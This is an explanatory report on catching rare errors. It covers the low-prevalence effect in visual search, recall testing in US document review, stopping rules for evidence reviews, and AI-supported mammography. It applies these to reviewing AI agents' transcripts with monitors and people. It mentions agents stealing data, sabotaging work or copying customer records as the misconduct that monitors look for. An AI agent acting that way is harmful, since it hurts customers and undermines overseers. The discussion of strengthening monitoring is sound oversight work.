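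Newer experiments are more encouraging. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, gave 102 people 250 images with a target in 10% of them. They added either 50 targets spread among the real images or a single block of 50 images, half with targets. Participants got feedback on the added images, and both methods increased detection of the real targets. False alarms stayed below about 2% and did not clearly change, but a small rise is hard to detect at rates this low. A rise from 1% to 1.5% would still mean 50% more needless bag searches.

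In the second experiment, 160 people searched for both a T and an O. When every planted target was of one kind, people became better at finding that kind but not the other. The third experiment tracked the eye movements of 32 people and found that planting targets raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6%. People looked earlier at items that resembled the planted targets, so they were less likely to overlook a real one. They did not look at more items or accept weaker evidence.

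Airports already plant targets by projecting fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags, mainly to train screeners and check their performance. The experiments suggest that this may also help screeners find real weapons, but only those similar to the planted ones. In the 2007 work, frequent water bottles did not help people find rare guns. A company that plants transcripts showing data theft should likewise not assume that its reviewers will get better at noticing sabotage.

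**Changing the incentives.** *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) reports four online experiments, each with 36 people who searched for any of three targets. When the rarer targets earned more points towards a lottery, people found them faster and missed fewer of them than when all targets earned the same. The effect of rarity shrank but did not disappear. Earlier studies had mixed results on whether rewards help at all. A larger reward for finding a target also gives people a reason to say "yes" more often, so an employer would need to penalise false alarms too.

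False feedback can have a similar effect. In one study that Peltier and Becker describe, when people correctly cleared an image, researchers told them 20% of the time that they had missed a target. Detections rose, but so did false alarms.

One method eliminated the effect by asking people to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of asking whether a target was present. When there was a target, people often picked it. But people also pick an item in every image without a target, so someone still has to decide which picks are real targets. When other researchers added that decision as a second step, the effect came back. To get around this, an organisation could have one person pick the most suspicious passage in each transcript and a different person judge it, but the second person would still see mostly harmless passages.

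### How a monitor's lapses differ

A monitor that reads each transcript in a fresh prompt does not see the ones that came before. As long as its prompt and settings stay the same, how common bad transcripts are in the collection cannot change how it judges any one of them. It is also not subject to fatigue, so it reads the last transcript of the day the same way as the first.

Prevalence can still affect a monitor in other ways. A classifier trained on very few bad examples can learn to label almost everything harmless, as happened in document review when researchers did not adjust for the imbalance. This resembles the human effect, but it happens during training and stays constant until someone retrains the classifier. A prompt that describes violations as extremely rare might also make a language model stricter.

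Rarity could also make a model stricter when the model reads several items in one prompt. In the repeated scans of Pillow, the judgments that changed between scans tended to fall in the same batches of code. This suggests that judgments within a batch can affect one another, but it does not show that rarity makes a model stricter.

The human experiments cannot show whether a language model behaves the same way, but an organisation can test its own monitor. It could present the same 50 bad transcripts twice, first in five batches of 20 with ten bad ones each, then in 50 batches of 20 with one each. If the monitor flags 45 of the bad transcripts in the first arrangement and only 30 in the second, it should read transcripts one at a time. The test should keep each bad transcript at the same position in its batch in both arrangements, so that an effect of position isn't mistaken for an effect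 of prevalence.

A monitor can also stop looking too soon within a single item, as in the repeated code scans. A model reading a very long transcript may miss a detail it would catch in a short one. Inserting the same violation at the beginning, middle and end of long transcripts would show whether length or position matters. Supervisors can watch for a simpler warning sign in human reviewers. Someone who starts clearing items unusually fast may be searching less of each one.

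The largest difference between human reviewers and an automated monitor is how much of a collection one weakness affects. People vary widely in how well they find rare targets. In one study of 40 people that Peltier and Becker cite, three found none and eight found all. If ten reviewers divide a collection, one reviewer's weakness affects about a tenth of it. A single monitor has the same weakness on every item, and running it again may not help, as with the Claude configuration that missed every file-access flaw in all five scans of one project.

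Using a monitor first can also make the reviewers' task easier by raising the share of bad transcripts they see. In the company's staged review, about 15% of the flagged transcripts that people checked were bad, compared with 0.9% when the strong monitor read everything. A prevalence of 15% still counts as low in these experiments, but the evidence suggests people would miss fewer bad transcripts than at 0.9%.

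The reviewers who sample unflagged transcripts have the hardest task, because only about one in 99,000 of those transcripts is bad. Their sensitivity also matters most to any estimate of what the monitor missed. The company could measure that sensitivity by mixing known bad transcripts into their ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. It would have to add them slowly, because planting many at once would make bad transcripts more common and could make the reviewers look more sensitive than they usually are.

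## What courts, evidence reviews and cancer screening require before review may stop

People who check a monitor's flags usually decide for themselves when to stop. Lawyers, medical researchers and radiologists have less freedom because other people depend on their reviews and can ask them to justify stopping. All three professions also use software to choose what to read first or most carefully, so a company deciding when to end a search of its AI transcripts can learn from their rules.

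### Document review in US lawsuits

In a US civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. The side that hands them over, called the producing party, runs its own search and makes the initial decision to stop. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits that decision in two ways.

Rule 26(b)(1) requires discovery to be proportional to the needs of the case. A judge considers, among other things, how important the issues are, how much money is in dispute, what each side can afford, and whether the burden of a search outweighs its likely benefit. According to the committee notes in EDRM's *Rule 26*, limits of this kind date from 1983, when the rule's drafters wanted judges to do more to discourage excessive discovery. Suppose 900,000 documents remain unread, about 450 of them are relevant, and each costs $1 to read. Reading them all would cost $900,000, or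 about $2,000 per relevant document. A judge might refuse to order that in a dispute over $500,000 but accept it in one over $5 billion.

Rule 26(g) makes a lawyer answerable for the search. By signing the response to the other side's request, the lawyer certifies that they first made a reasonable inquiry, and a judge can penalise a lawyer who signs without making one. Neither rule sets a recall target, so a lawyer may stop before finding every relevant document, but has to be able to explain why stopping was reasonable.

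Some courts specify how to test this. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois issued a detailed protocol in a case over chicken prices, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018). Maura Grossman, who developed the knee rule and the target method with Gordon Cormack, signed it as special master, an expert the court appoints to handle part of a case.

Under the protocol, a producing party that uses technology-assisted review first tells the other side which software it will use and how it will train the software and check quality. The other side has seven days to raise concerns. Once the producing party reasonably believes that it has found substantially all the relevant documents, it draws a random sample of 3,000. The sample contains 500 documents that the review marked relevant, 500 that a person read and marked irrelevant, and 2,000 that nobody read because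 the software ranked them too low. The producing party mixes the three groups, and a lawyer who knows the case judges every document without knowing its group or how anyone marked it before.

The table applies this to the earlier example, in which reviewers read 100,000 of 1,000,000 documents and marked 2,100 as relevant. The expert's judgments are invented.

| Group | Documents | Sampled | Relevant, according to the expert | Estimated relevant in the group |
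|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Marked relevant | 2,100 | 500 | 450 | 1,890 |
| Read and marked irrelevant | 97,900 | 500 | 1 | 196 |
| Never read | 900,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 450 |

Estimated recall is 1,890 / (1,890 + 196 + 450), or about 75%. Unlike an elusion test, this calculation also counts relevant documents that a reviewer read and dismissed, and excludes documents that a reviewer marked relevant by mistake.

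When relevant documents are this rare, a single document can decide the result. Estimated recall would have been 91% if the expert had found no relevant documents among the 2,000 unread ones, and 63% if the expert had found two. The protocol works much better when relevant documents are common. If the review had marked 80,000 documents relevant and 120,000 irrelevant, and the expert had found 450, 25 and 20 relevant documents in the three samples, estimated recall would have been about 84%. Finding one more relevant document in the unread sample would have lowered it by less than half a percentage point.

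The producing party gives the other side the full table of judgments, the recall estimate, and a copy of every relevant, non-privileged document in the sample that the review missed. The two sides then discuss whether the review is substantially complete. If they disagree, the special master decides, and either side can ask the court to review the decision. If the unread or dismissed documents still include a substantial number that are relevant, important and not duplicates, the review continues and the producing party may have to repeat the test.

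The protocol describes a recall of roughly 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but a party can pass with less or fail with more. Ten missed copies of a routine price list matter less than one missed email in which two competitors agree on a price. The other side can make this argument because it sees the missed documents as well as the recall figure.

The test covers only the documents left after the parties have applied keywords and other filters, on the assumption that this collection is complete. If the keywords kept 80% of the relevant documents and the review found 75% of those, the producing party would have found only 60% overall.

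A party whose lawyers read every document must pass the same test, except that all 2,500 documents from outside the "relevant" group come from those a person marked irrelevant. A 1985 study supports this equal treatment. David Blair and M. E. Maron tested keyword searches on about 40,000 documents from a lawsuit. The lawyers believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found only about 20%.

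In 2011, Grossman and Cormack used results from a government-sponsored contest to compare technology-assisted and manual reviews of the same five requests. The technology-assisted reviews, in which people read only about 2% of the documents, averaged 77% recall and 85% precision, compared with 59% and 32% for the manual reviews. The difference in precision was statistically significant, but the difference in recall was not, and most of the technology-assisted results came from Cormack's own team. The reviews also used much older software than today's language models, so a party that relies on a language model would need to test its own review, which it could do with the same blind sample.

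### Evidence reviews in medicine

A systematic review collects all the studies that bear on a medical question, such as whether a drug works. Researchers search several databases, then screen the titles and abstracts to decide which studies to read in full. Two people typically screen every record independently, as widely used guidelines recommend (Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2024, *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria*).

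The guidelines are stricter about the final decision than about the initial screening. Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes medical evidence reviews, allows one person to screen titles and abstracts, according to a handbook passage quoted in Booth's *Study Selection*. But the handbook calls for two people to read the full text of each remaining study and decide independently whether it belongs in the review.

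In an evidence review, the research team decides when to stop, and no opposing party receives a sample of what the team missed. The main check is that the team has to describe how it searched for and selected studies, so other researchers can, at least in principle, repeat the work. Guidelines also tell teams to miss as few studies as possible. If studies with disappointing results are harder to find, a review that misses them can make a treatment look better than it is.

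Callaghan and colleagues counted 46 screening tools in January 2024, many of which rank records by likely relevance. Yet Dolin, Langford and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulation Study Assessing a Stopping Rule to Reduce Literature Review Title*, note that reviewers often still screen every record. Even then, ranking can help. Some of the team can start reading relevant studies in full while others finish screening, or two people can screen the records near the top of the ranking and one person those further down.

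Teams carry on to the end partly because the guidance gives them little support for stopping early. Cochrane's handbook has described ranked screening since version 6.0, and since version 6.3 has cited research suggesting that the problem of when to stop can be overcome. But version 6.4, which was current when Callaghan and colleagues wrote, did not recommend stopping early. Guidance from the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes reviews of social policy, mentions ranking only as a way to find relevant studies sooner. EPPI Centre's *Stopping Criteria for Priority Screening*, a guide from a research group that develops review software, says there are "no hard and fast rules".

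Cochrane may update its handbook, and LSHTM, a public health university in London, has advertised a talk on stopping criteria in anticipation. Cochrane, Campbell and two other organisations have already agreed on general principles for using AI. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis across Cochrane* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) calls for human oversight and full reporting of any AI that makes or suggests judgments. Cochrane adds that researchers remain responsible for the review and must ensure that AI does not weaken its methods. A team that let software decide when to stop screening would therefore have to disclose and defend that choice.

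Callaghan and colleagues propose that such a team should have to show that its stopping rule meets three conditions. The rule should aim for a recall target the team chooses, let the team state how confident it can be of having reached that target, and not require guessing a setting whose right value depends on the result of the screening. A rule of stopping after 50 irrelevant records in a row fails the third condition, because nobody can know beforehand whether 50 is the right number for a given collection.

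They cite an evaluation that tested the 50-in-a-row rule on several review datasets, with 100 rankings of each. In the worst 5% of cases, reviewers would have found 53% of the relevant studies or fewer. Yet the most common saving in work was zero, because reviewers often reached the end of the list before meeting the rule's condition for stopping.

Callaghan and colleagues want a rule with 95% confidence to stop too early in no more than 5% of tests for each combination of dataset, ranking software and recall target. They argue that a team able to tolerate more missed studies should lower its target or its confidence level instead of choosing an unreliable rule that saves more work. Two of them, Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, developed the hypergeometric stopping rule described earlier, which fits these conditions better than most heuristics. But the conditions are reasonable for any team that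 has to tell readers how much it may have missed.

Meeting these requirements can use up most of the savings from stopping early. Dolin and colleagues tested a rule that, like the target method, uses a random sample to work out how confident reviewers can be about recall. They ran 2,000 simulations on each of six datasets in which two people had screened every record.

| Records in the dataset | Typical saving at 95% recall and 95% confidence |
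|---|---:|
| 2,996 and 3,801 | 32–38% |
| 1,267 and 1,497 | 10–15% |
| Two datasets with under 500 | Under 10% |

Raising both recall and confidence to 99% cut the saving to below 10% even on the largest dataset. The sample sizes required by the target method show why. In a large collection, reviewers need 59 randomly chosen relevant records for 95% recall with 95% confidence, but 459 for 99% recall with 99% confidence. Many reviews do not have 459 relevant records in total. Small collections need somewhat fewer, but reviewers may still have to read most of the records to assemble the sample.

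A team may decide not to stop screening early even when doing so would save a good deal of time. If two people each spend a minute on every record, skipping a third of 3,801 records saves about 42 hours in total. That is a modest part of a project that can take many months, and the team would have to defend stopping early to editors and readers.

These simulations measure how well a shortened review reproduces human decisions. They treat those decisions as correct, so they cannot show whether software would have found a relevant study that both reviewers wrongly excluded. To compare human and machine review fairly, researchers need to establish which studies are relevant without relying on either.

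### Double reading in breast screening

Breast screening provides such an answer, because a cancer that everyone misses may grow until a doctor diagnoses it. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. They clear the woman until her next screening or call her back for further tests (known as "recall", but unrelated to recall in document review). In Sweden, a radiologist can also refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together.

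Radiologists decide when to stop looking at one woman's images, but not how many readings she gets. European guidelines recommend two, and Sweden has national benchmarks for how many women a programme calls back. To replace some of the reading with AI, a programme needs evidence that the change will not miss more cancers or alarm too many healthy women.

The Swedish MASAI trial set out to provide it. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported or standard reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, a system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored below 10, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. For scores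 of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas, and radiologists could display the marks after finishing their own reading.

The AI never cleared a woman or called one back by itself. Radiologists were told to call back women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they called back only 39% of them. The trial therefore compared one radiologist with AI, plus a second radiologist for the riskiest cases, against two radiologists without AI. It supports replacing most second readings with AI, but does not show that AI could replace the first.

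Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the woman's next screening, or within two years of her last screening.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---:|---:|
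| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists supported by AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. This design can cut readings by at most about half, because a radiologist still reads every mammogram.

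The researchers decided beforehand that AI-supported reading would pass if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers than standard reading. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI passed narrowly. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) attributes the 12% difference to the AI, but a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance. The 27% difference in aggressive interval cancers, 43 cases compared with 59, could easily be due to chance too.

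The rise in sensitivity may also overstate the benefit to women. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer interval cancers followed. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet screening and follow-up together found 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. More likely, the AI helped find some cancers that would otherwise have been found after the follow-up ended, or never. Each such cancer raises the measured sensitivity, whether or not finding it early helped the woman.

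Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, and early treatment can make a large difference to these. Another 23 were in situ (they had not spread beyond where they began), and about half were the most aggressive grade. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade, which is the most likely to lead to unnecessary treatment. However, AI-supported reading found fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 compared with 40), which can be hard to see on a mammogram. This could be chance, but the overall detection rate can rise even when detection of one type gets worse.

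The trial cannot show which part of the system produced the benefit. The marks may have helped radiologists notice tumours, and the scores may have changed how they judged what they saw. The researchers intended the scores to tell radiologists how likely cancer was, so that they would raise fewer false alarms when it was unlikely and miss fewer cancers when it was likely. This deliberately uses the low-prevalence effect, and a company could try it by showing reviewers a monitor's risk score with each transcript.

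Other studies also found more cancers when radiologists worked with AI, but the size of the increase varied. In ScreenTrustCAD, which *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises, replacing one of two radiologists with AI led to 4% more cancers found, with a confidence interval from no change to 9% more. AI alone found 2% fewer than two radiologists, which was within the limit the researchers had set. The same paper advises against combining these results with MASAI's because the trials were designed to answer different questions. In Germany's PRAIM study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. PRAIM did not assign women at random, so differences between the groups may explain some of that gap.

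MASAI used one AI system and one make of mammography machine in one country, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. A programme with different equipment or less experienced staff could get different results.

### Where AI monitoring differs

In the chicken case, the opposing side sees documents that the review missed and has an incentive to argue that they matter. A company that screens its own agents' transcripts usually has no such opponent, and its staff may prefer not to find more problems. It could give the role to an outside reviewer who judges a blind sample, receives every missed case and can demand that the search continue. The sample would have to be far larger than 3,000 because bad transcripts are so rare among the unflagged ones.

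Tumours missed by breast screening grow, women see doctors and a cancer registry records the diagnosis, so researchers learn about many misses without rereading the images. But not every interval cancer (one diagnosed between screenings) was a mistake. ecancer cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted only 20–30% of interval cancers on the previous mammogram.

If an agent copies customer records, the victims may never notice. Complaints and security incidents may reveal some misses, but comparing two monitors this way would take an enormous number of transcripts. MASAI had about 90 interval cancers in each group and still could not rule out an 18% increase. If each monitor missed ten bad transcripts per million, the company would need about nine million transcripts per monitor to collect 90 misses if every miss came to light, and 90 million if only one in ten did.

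**The reviewer does not control the error limits.** Guidelines and national benchmarks constrain a screening programme, and the MASAI researchers fixed their limits before seeing the results. A limit fixed in advance can still be too loose. The trial's first safety analysis, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (2023), required AI-supported reading to find more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women. Standard reading found 5.1, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, so the AI group could have found 40% fewer than that and still passed. The later 20% limit on extra interval cancers was much stricter.

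A company that monitors its own agents often sets its own limit and can loosen it when reviewers fall behind. A 20% limit like MASAI's would have ruled out the staged review described earlier, which misses 14 or 15 bad transcripts, about 45% more than the ten missed when the strong monitor reads everything. The staged review costs $474,000 less, and a company could still decide that the saving justifies the extra misses. But it should have to argue for that openly, before it knows which arrangement its reviewers would prefer.
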